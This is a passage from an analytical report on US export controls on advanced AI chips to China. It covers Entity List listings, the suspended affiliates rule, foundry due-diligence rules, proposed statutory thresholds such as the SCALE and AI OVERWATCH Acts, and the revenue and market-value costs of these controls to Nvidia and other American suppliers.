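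Biren's BR100 chip has a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's. Under a threshold alone, Biren could have designed a weaker chip, as Nvidia did. The listing removed that option because it applied to the buyer, whatever the chip's performance. BIS also attached a foreign direct product rule, so factories abroad needed a licence to use American technology to make chips for the two companies. Goujon and Kleinhans point out that designers like these depend on advanced foreign factories such as TSMC's, even if they write all their own software.

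The 140 entities that BIS listed in December 2024 were based in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. For some of the chip factories among them, the listing's licence requirement replaced the earlier rule based on what the factory made, according to CSIS. An American supplier could therefore tell from such a customer's name that it needed a licence, and no longer had to judge whether the factory was making advanced chips.

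The size of the December listing shows that BIS can name many buyers at once after it has investigated them. But the rule against supplying advanced factories dated from October 2022, so companies that hid behind intermediaries had up to 26 months to buy equipment before they were listed.

### Subsidiaries and front companies

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the organisations and addresses that BIS names. A subsidiary counts as "legally distinct" from its listed parent, so it can buy goods that the parent cannot, unless the exporter has reason to think it will pass them on. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that this standard applies again. BIS therefore had to name the subsidiaries of Biren and Moore Threads individually, and the listing would not have covered any subsidiary that either company founded later.

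A front company is harder to catch because it may have no visible link to the listed company. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei. Huawei nevertheless obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a company called Sophgo, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, after Huawei had received the dies.

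The response lags for the three best-known targets were similar:

| Named target | Start of the problem | Named control | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | August 2022 (BR100 unveiled) | Entity List, October 2023 | About 14 months |
| Nvidia's H20 | Early 2024 (first orders) | Letter, April 2025 | About 14 months |
| Sophgo | 2023 (first dies from TSMC) | Entity List, January 2025 | At least 12 months |

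Naming is the fastest control on a product or buyer that officials already know about and want to stop, because it can take effect the same day. It does nothing about those they have not identified. Sophgo could keep ordering until someone discovered what it was doing, and listing it did not stop Huawei from finding another intermediary.

BIS has tried to cover buyers it has not named by extending each listing to the companies that a listed organisation owns, and by treating certain chips as controlled until someone shows that they are not.

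### Extending a listing to affiliates

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule covered any foreign company in which listed organisations owned 50% or more. Ownership could be direct or indirect, and exporters had to add together the shares of different listed owners. The rule applied to owners on the Entity List, on a separate list of military buyers and on parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. BIS modelled it on the Treasury's long-standing 50% rule for financial sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

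Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a parts trader and another owns 25%. Neither has a majority, but together they own 55%, so the rule covers the trader. An exporter has to apply the stricter of the two owners' licence conditions. If the trader sets up a wholly owned subsidiary, the rule covers that company too from the day it exists, even if BIS does not know about it.

This works like a performance threshold, with ownership as the measure. It removes the delay in responding to new subsidiaries, but a company can design around it, much as Nvidia did with TPP. If the two owners in the example reduced their combined stake to 49%, the trader would fall below the limit. A front company run by associates, with no listed owner on paper, would not be covered either.

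The rule also moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. They can search the Entity List for a customer's name in seconds, but finding out who owns the customer may require records from several countries. The rule took effect immediately, with only a limited temporary licence for some transactions. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that this was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership information.

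China announced worldwide controls on rare earths and related goods on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China agreed to suspend those controls in exchange for a one-year suspension of the rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The timing suggests China was at least partly retaliating, although the two governments had other trade disputes at the time.

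BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after issuing it. The H20 restriction had lasted about four months before officials granted licences, so a narrow control is not always easier to reverse. The affiliates rule affected far more companies, which gave China a stronger reason to demand its removal. Thompson Hine points out that the suspension applied to affiliates in every country, including countries that had offered the United States nothing in return.

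The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China responded by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended its suspension of measures against 11 entities on a separate blacklist for two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) traced that decision to trade talks held in New York and Washington in September.

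The affiliates rule was therefore still suspended in early December 2026. Unless BIS acts again, exporters will have to apply it from January.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese group's new subsidiary in Malaysia from the start, whether or not BIS has listed anyone in the group. But exporters still have to identify the parent, which is difficult when the buyer is a front company set up to hide it.

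### Treating unknown chips as controlled

The Sophgo case showed the risk of foundries relying on customers for performance figures. Some designers had misrepresented their chips, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), and a contract could bar the foundry from analysing the design file to check.

BIS also found that chips below its October 2023 warning sign for foundries, 50 billion transistors, could exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die just under that number and have a packaging company combine it with others into a more powerful product.

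Under its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS presumes that a logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or below and exported by a foundry or packaging company is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres, reversing the earlier assumption. BIS issued the rule on 15 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

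JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

- a designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorised" designer, attests that the chip is below the performance threshold
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations, and verifies the number of transistors
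- a packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and verifies the number.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

BIS chose these tests because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. But neither test measures AI performance directly. A data-centre chip with a third of the A100's circuitry would still need a licence for China, but it would contain only about 18 billion transistors, so the foundry would not recognise it from the count.

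Unlike the Entity List, the approved lists name the companies BIS trusts, so a new or unknown designer has to qualify or pass another test. The presumption therefore applies to a front company from the day it is founded. It also applies to honest start-ups, but the transistor tests gave small designers a way to get chips made before receiving BIS approval.

The rule's legal basis became uncertain within months. BIS had tied the presumption to a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. It was then unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC still had to make these checks before sending unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China. Many companies appeared to assume that it did, but in August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was still asking BIS to confirm this.

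BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder for designers in certain countries to overcome.

Designers can no longer rely on either transistor test if they or their ultimate parents are based in China, Russia or another country in the groups BIS treats as a concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to the South Korean press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Unless these designers qualify as approved or authorised, the exporter must get a licence.

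이 describes the workaround that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The change also affects manufacturers that had found the tests useful. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are South Korean, including Samsung. Small designers without approval had been the main users of that route.

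For designers in the five added countries, BIS now tests the company's location instead of the chip. The location test covers new front companies there without anyone having to discover them, but it also subjects every legitimate designer there to extra checks. A front company elsewhere can still use the transistor tests if it conceals its Chinese owner.

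## Can a threshold be made to adjust itself?

A fixed limit on AI chips becomes outdated as hardware improves, so someone has to decide when to change it. By 2026 the US government was considering three approaches. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could keep revising the limit by regulation. Officials could tie the limit to the best chips made in China, so that it would rise as Chinese production improved. Or Congress could write the figures into law and stop BIS from changing them for a time. Only the second approach would make the limit adjust itself, and the main proposal for doing so would probably block almost all sales at recent Chinese production levels.

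### Revision by BIS: the H200 rule

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China and AMD sell a comparable chip, the MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' published specifications place the main chips as follows:

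| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit. BIS probably started from the two chips it wanted to release and set the limits just above the stronger one. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

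The rule caps shipments to China at half of American sales. BIS measures both by adding up the TPP of all the units shipped to each market from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Khawam (2026) reports in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the cap could allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

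The cap is the only part of the rule that changes without an amendment. It rises while American customers buy the H200 and levels off when they switch to newer chips. But American sales are a poor guide to how many chips China could safely have.

Exporters must also certify that a sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. The promise about capacity is hard to make when a foundry's advanced production lines are full. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

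Critics doubt that BIS can check all this. Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "significant verification challenges", partly because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, concluded that no policy allowing sales to China could be both enforceable and safe. He would ban all exports of AI chips to China.

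The rule does not seem to have opened a lasting market. Washington's licensing terms delayed shipments. Beijing told large technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors not to expect revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. The article does not report how many H200s Nvidia sold before it stopped, or any sales of the MI325X. The performance limits cannot explain the weak sales, because both chips were below them.

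BIS published the rule within weeks of the administration's announcement, whereas it had taken 8 to 14 months to cover each chip Nvidia redesigned for China. The agency can evidently revise a limit quickly once the White House has decided. Exporters therefore face a limit that can change whenever trade policy does.

### A limit tied to Chinese production

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had proposed a different approach, which he called a rolling technical threshold. In a letter, he asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to allow exports to China only of chips marginally better than the best chip China could make in commercial quantities (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He objected to tying the limit to American technology, for example by selling China "our fourth best chip". Such a limit rises whenever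 American chips improve, even if Chinese chips do not.

He also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Chinese customers renting chips from American cloud companies would face the same performance limit as those buying them.

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The process would have four steps:

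1. Within 180 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of AI hardware. These must include computing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory.
2. Within another 90 days, they report to Congress on the quality and quantity of AI hardware made in China and other countries of concern.
3. They identify the best Chinese chip made at scale, meaning in steady production at a volume that could meet at least 25% of annual demand for AI hardware in those countries.
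4. Within a year of the act becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary sets a limit no higher than 110% of that chip's performance.

BIS would have to refuse any application above the limit and could also refuse those below it. The act would also create a presumption of denial for any sale that would bring the AI hardware in countries of concern, plus the hardware they can use remotely, above 5% of the amount in the United States. That is half the ceiling in Moolenaar's letter.

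### Which Nvidia chips would pass?

Moolenaar's letter names Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's leading AI chip. Huawei rates it at 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the following limit:

TPP of the 910C = 800 × 16 = 12,800

Export limit = 1.10 × 12,800 = 14,080

Huawei gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 3,200 gigabytes per second and its interconnect bandwidth as 784. Adding 10% to each produces limits of 3,520 and about 862.

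| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Below all three limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit based on the 910C | 14,080 | 3,520 | 862 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,000 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | About 4,000 | 900 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | About 3,350 | 900 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | No |

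Of these chips, only the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, would pass. The H20 would fail on memory and interconnect, although it has less than a fifth of the 910C's computing power. The bill does not specify whether a chip must pass on every measure. If officials used TPP alone, the H20 would pass, and Nvidia could bring an H200 below the limit by disabling about 11% of its computing power.

Officials would also have to decide which Chinese chip is the most capable. Huawei's 2025 product roadmap lists its newer Ascend 950PR with a TPP of 8,000, well below the 910C's, but an interconnect bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second. A limit based on the 950PR would be much lower for computing power and much higher for interconnect bandwidth than one based on the 910C.

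This example assumes that China makes the 910C at scale, but by the bill's definition it probably does not. Huawei was expected to make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which would reach 25% of demand only if Chinese buyers wanted no more than 800,000 AI chips a year. Khawam reports that they have expressed demand for millions. Khawam's comparison with the January cap implies that China will make about 450,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. Even if these were all the same model, that model would reach 25% of demand only if buyers wanted 1.8 million or fewer a year.

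If no Chinese chip passes, the SCALE Act requires BIS to refuse all applications for AI hardware, so it would probably begin as a ban. That is hard to reconcile with its supporters' case for it. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes a system in which American companies keep competing wherever they can do so safely. The bill defines AI hardware mainly by existing control list entries, and the H20 is just outside the main one, so the ban would cover the H20 only if the Commerce Secretary added it.

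The 5% ceiling could be just as restrictive. In his letter, Moolenaar estimated that American companies would deploy about 14 million AI chips in 2025. If the United States had 14 million chips comparable to the H200, the ceiling would be 700,000. The January rule's cap of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents would exceed that even if China had no other AI chips. The comparison is rough because the 14 million chips vary in power and American companies may have installed some of them abroad.

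As Huawei makes more and better chips, the rolling limit on each American chip rises. But Huawei's chips also count towards the 5% ceiling, which leaves less room for imports. Nvidia could therefore sell better chips to China, but fewer of them.

### Who would measure Chinese output?

The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would need to know how many working chips China makes, where it makes them and how many its companies want. The bill excludes chips designed in China but made abroad, so analysts would have to count the Ascend dies made in China separately from those Huawei obtained from TSMC. The bill does not specify how to treat a processor made in China that uses South Korean memory.

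Some of the evidence would come from intelligence, which the Secretary could put in a classified annex. Exporters would then know the limit but could not check all the reasons for it. In his letter, Moolenaar called for a yearly intelligence assessment with medium or high confidence, but the bill sets no minimum confidence level.

Demand may be the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on the controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 might order several Huawei chips instead, rent computing power abroad or give up the project. The bill does not specify which of these counts as demand.

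China could also influence the result. Beijing could reduce measured demand by discouraging purchases, as it did with the H20 in 2025. It could push manufacturers to concentrate on one model so that the model reaches 25%. Huawei could overstate a chip's performance, since TPP calculations normally use the manufacturer's claims, but American officials could buy the chip and test it. If Beijing wanted to protect Huawei from American competition, it could instead hide some of Huawei's output to keep the limit low.

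China would probably gain little by exaggerating a chip's performance. The chip would have to be one that China really makes in large numbers, and a modest exaggeration would raise the limit only modestly. But a limit mistakenly set too high would be hard to correct, because it could not fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary told Congress in writing that a reduction was necessary to address a specific national security threat.

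Annual updates would also leave time for chipmakers to design around the limit. The Secretary could not add, change or remove a measure until 24 months after the first report to Congress. If Nvidia found a useful feature that officials did not measure, as it did with the H20's memory bandwidth, BIS could not respond quickly under the act and would have to use its other powers, such as sending the company a letter.

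### Does a small advantage keep buyers dependent?

Moolenaar wants Chinese developers to keep relying on American chips without becoming much more capable as a result. He argues that these developers will have no good alternative for the foreseeable future, citing a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended sales of the much more capable H200 with a similar argument, that strict controls help the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon win customers from American companies.

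*Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (Inside Trade, 2025) reports that a technology group praised the rolling threshold, while security advocates again called for strict prohibitions. One critic doubted that the United States could create a lasting dependence that China "desperately wants to avoid".

Beijing's response to the H200 supports the critics. The H200 has about 23% more TPP and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, a much larger advantage than the SCALE Act would allow. Beijing still held back orders. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told Chinese state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

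Khawam also quotes analysts who think Beijing was bargaining for better terms. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis expects China to get the best chips it can while building up its own industry. On this view, Chinese companies would still buy American chips, but these purchases would not stop Beijing from developing replacements.

Software could make a 10% advantage in hardware more valuable than it looks, because developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips have to spend time and money to switch. This gives companies a reason to stay with Nvidia, but it matters less to a government that is willing to make them bear the cost.

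### Figures written into law

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put the figures in a statute, so BIS could not change them for a time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, less than a week after the H200 rule took effect. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill. Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, introduced a companion bill with bipartisan support on 30 April.

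The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) creates two classes of data-centre chip. BIS would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before licensing a "covered" chip for China, and would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" one.

| Class | Tests (a chip needs to meet only one) |
|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| Covered | TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more |
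| Covered | TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more |
| Covered | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more |
| Covered | Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more |
| Covered | Memory and interconnect bandwidth adding up to 1,700 GB/s or more |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| Restricted | TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 21 or more |
| Restricted | First marketed after 1 January 2026 and meets any of the three covered tests that use TPP |

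The three TPP tests for covered chips come from the limits BIS set in October 2023. The bandwidth tests close the gap Nvidia used for the H20, whose memory bandwidth is almost three times the new limit. The H200 and MI325X would be covered chips, while Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, would be restricted. The bill exempts CPUs, so the threshold would not apply to ordinary server processors.

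The launch-date test targets chips designed to fall just below a limit. A new chip with a TPP of 20,000 would be restricted, while the MI325X, which has a higher TPP, would only be covered. Oddly, BIS would also have to refuse a new chip with the A100's performance, even though it could still license the much faster H200.

Khawam writes that this test prevents companies from designing future chips around the rules. But it does not include the bandwidth tests, so Nvidia could launch another chip with the H20's low TPP and density and even faster memory, and BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

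Congress would have little power to stop a licence during the notice period. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the same figures as the Senate bill and adds a joint resolution to block a sale, which the President could veto. Congress has had the same power over arms exports since the 1970s, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions without blocking a sale, according to Khawam. Notification would still make each licence visible and give opponents time to object.

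### How long the figures would stay fixed

Under both texts, BIS could not change the statutory figures until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary submits a national AI strategy to Congress. Any change would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and consultation with Congress, and it must not harm national security. BIS would also have to refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the Secretary submits the strategy. The Senate bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but this rule would give an administration that favours exports a reason to finish it quickly.

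If the strategy took six months, the figures would stay fixed for at least two and a half years. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips, the best American chip at the end of that period would be about 3.3 times as powerful as the best one at the start. The freeze would therefore widen the gap between what American and Chinese customers could buy from Nvidia, as the bill's supporters want.

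The freeze would restrict loosening more than tightening. The definition of a covered chip includes anything BIS classifies under the existing AI chip entry, so BIS could still extend the notice requirement to more chips by amending that entry. It could not exempt a chip that meets one of the statutory tests this way.

A fixed limit also stays the same as Chinese chips improve. If Huawei began mass-producing a chip better than the H200, BIS would still have to refuse sales of a comparable new Nvidia chip, and Congress would have to pass another bill to change that. Under the SCALE Act, the limit could rise in that situation.

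The AI OVERWATCH Act has come much closer to passing than the SCALE Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and a bill on tracking chips to the annual defence bill, but not the SCALE Act. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed on 3 December. Five days later, House leaders released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

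The final version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. Lawmakers would have 30 days to stop a licence for any other advanced chip, Faisal reports. The Commerce Department would also have to introduce licensing for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Congress had not yet passed the bill on 9 December. At the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the computing power of Nvidia's best chip would roughly double during those 18 months.

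## What do broad and narrow controls cost the exporting country's own firms?

When a control stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, the company loses that sale but may be able to sell it to someone else. The cost depends on demand from other buyers as well as on how much trade the rule covers, so a narrow control can hurt a supplier more than a broad one.

Lost sales are the most obvious cost. A performance threshold covers a company's best products, which customers in other countries usually want too. A control on a named buyer covers less trade, but that buyer's suppliers bear the whole loss.

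Companies write off stock mostly when a control takes them by surprise. If a company has built a product for one market and the government closes that market overnight, the company has to scrap the stock or sell it cheaply. A government letter about a single product is the most likely to cause this, because the company gets no notice.

Companies comply with a threshold by measuring their products, and with a list of buyers by investigating their customers. This work can lead to lost sales. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2007 American rule that required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. Small exporters had trouble working out their customers' ties to the Chinese military, and many companies avoided any sale that looked legally risky.

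Two further costs take longer to appear. Companies fund research largely from revenue, so a big enough loss of sales can leave less money for it. Customers may also switch to another supplier and stay there after the government lifts the control. A threshold that applies to a whole country gives every buyer there a reason to switch, whereas a listing gives that reason first to the company it names.

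### The H20 write-down

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before a letter requiring an export licence stopped shipments. According to its results for that quarter, it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts, which was less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of because it could reuse some materials.

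Adding the write-off charge to the lost sales would count some of the money twice. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100. If the government blocks the sale before production starts, the company loses $60 of profit. If the chip is already in a warehouse, the company loses the full $100, which includes the $40 write-off.

Nvidia took the write-down because it had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers for it, not because the control was broad. The letter covered only that chip and its equivalents. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its MI308 for the same reason. The October 2023 threshold covered far more products, including the A100, H100, A800 and H800, but Nvidia told investors at the time that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand for its chips was strong worldwide.

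### How demand elsewhere replaced China

China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue has fallen from about a fifth or a quarter to almost nothing. The table uses figures that Nvidia gave investors. From 2025 it counts only chips that needed a licence, so it may slightly understate China's share.

| Period | China's share of data-centre revenue | What Nvidia could sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to October 2023 | 20–25% | A800 and H800 |
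| Quarter to January 2024 | About 5% | Weaker chips only |
| Quarter to April 2025 | About 12% | H20, until 9 April |
| Quarter to July 2025 | None from the H20 | H20 only with a licence |
| Quarter to October 2025 | About 0.1% | H20 with a licence |
| Quarter to October 2026 | About 2.2% | H200 with a licence |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | None | H200 with a licence |

These percentages make the loss look larger than it was in dollars. China's share of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2023 was worth roughly $3 billion to $3.6 billion. Three years later, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. China's share fell so sharply mainly because sales elsewhere grew. Fortune reported that data-centre revenue rose 56% to $41.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, without any H20 sales to China. Nvidia put the figure for the quarter to October 2026 at $107.6 billion,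 110% more than a year earlier.

Nvidia might still have earned much more with free access to China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarises earnings calls. That is about $12.5 billion a quarter. If Nvidia had earned that on top of the $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter to October 2025, China would have accounted for about 20% of the total, close to its share before October 2023. Huang's estimate is therefore roughly what Nvidia would have earned in China if its sales there had grown as fast as its sales elsewhere.

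Nvidia could have earned all of that only if it had been able to make the extra chips. On the same call, it described its cloud customers as sold out and named memory and foundry capacity among the limits on growth. When a company can sell everything it makes, a chip it cannot send to China goes to another customer, perhaps at a similar price. The loss grows when supply catches up with demand. The H20 was an exception even during the shortage, because customers outside China could buy better chips.

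### Which government stopped the sales?

From April to August 2025, Nvidia needed an American licence for the H20 and had none. The $10.5 billion of sales that it reported losing or expected to lose up to July is therefore a fair measure of the revenue the letter cost it.

After August, both governments were involved. Nvidia could sell some H20s, but its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). H20 sales in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 were about $50 million.

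The H200 followed a similar path. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, disclosed in mid-July 2026 that deliveries to China had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In late August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia was still leaving China out of its forecasts. Faisal attributed the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter ending in October to less advanced chips, but Kress told investors that they came from licensed products in the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

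Kress did not explain why Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests a reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The number in storage is two-thirds of what Khawam thought the American cap might allow. By late 2026, Beijing was probably limiting sales more than Washington was.

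American policy still added to the cost of each sale. Nvidia's H200 chips are made in Taiwan, and under the licensing arrangement they had to enter the United States, where they were subject to a 25% tariff, before going on to China.

Critics of the controls would argue that Beijing's restrictions are also a delayed cost of American policy, because Chinese officials learned from the earlier bans not to depend on Nvidia. This is plausible, but China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before October 2022. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* lists state chip funds from 2014 and 2019, worth 139 billion and 204 billion yuan. Beijing might have protected Huawei once its chips were good enough, even without American restrictions.

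Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, even without China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

### What a listing costs the suppliers

Narrow controls can be expensive for the exporting country's own firms. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that controls on a few hundred named Chinese organisations did a great deal of harm to American companies.

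The researchers compiled the names of 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List, its list of military buyers, or the milder Unverified List, which is for organisations whose use of American goods BIS has not been able to check. They then used a commercial database of supplier relationships to identify the American companies that sold to these organisations.

When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's shares lost an average of 2.5% within 20 trading days, with most of the fall in the first few days. This estimate measures the loss relative to how each supplier's shares normally moved with the wider market. The sample had 250 such events between 2010 and 2022 and 156 suppliers. The loss was worth $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

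The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value spread over more than a decade, so it is not comparable with Nvidia's lost sales. It is also imprecise. In one version of the calculation, the average fall was 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 3.8%. If the total changes in proportion, the range is roughly $70 billion to $180 billion. Investors may also have been pricing in the risk of further listings or Chinese retaliation.

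The companies' accounts show that much of the damage was real. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Measure | Change for affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
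| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also became more cautious about lending to affected suppliers. Using confidential loan records from 38 banks, the researchers found that these suppliers received smaller term loans, paid higher interest margins and had less time to repay. Their credit lines did not change.

A listing did this much harm partly because suppliers also gave up other Chinese customers. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, and took on 60 to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or being held liable if a customer resold goods to a listed company. The suppliers did not make up the difference elsewhere. Three years later, they had no more American customers than before, and the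 share of their customers from Europe or from allied countries in Asia had not risen significantly.

The researchers left 17 of the 156 cases out of the comparison of accounts, mostly ones in which the first listing had barely affected the supplier. This makes harm easier to find, although they report similar but less precise results with those cases included. The study is also a working paper, which the bank circulated to invite comments.

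Although a listing names only one buyer, suppliers usually need a licence to sell that buyer nearly any American product, including ordinary ones that no performance threshold would cover. A supplier of cables or connectors to Huawei could lose its customer even though US officials were not worried about those parts. The researchers therefore showed that controls on a few large buyers can be expensive, but they did not show the same for controls on a few products. They also could not compare listings with the AI chip threshold, because most of their data comes from before October 2022.

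### Customers who do not come back

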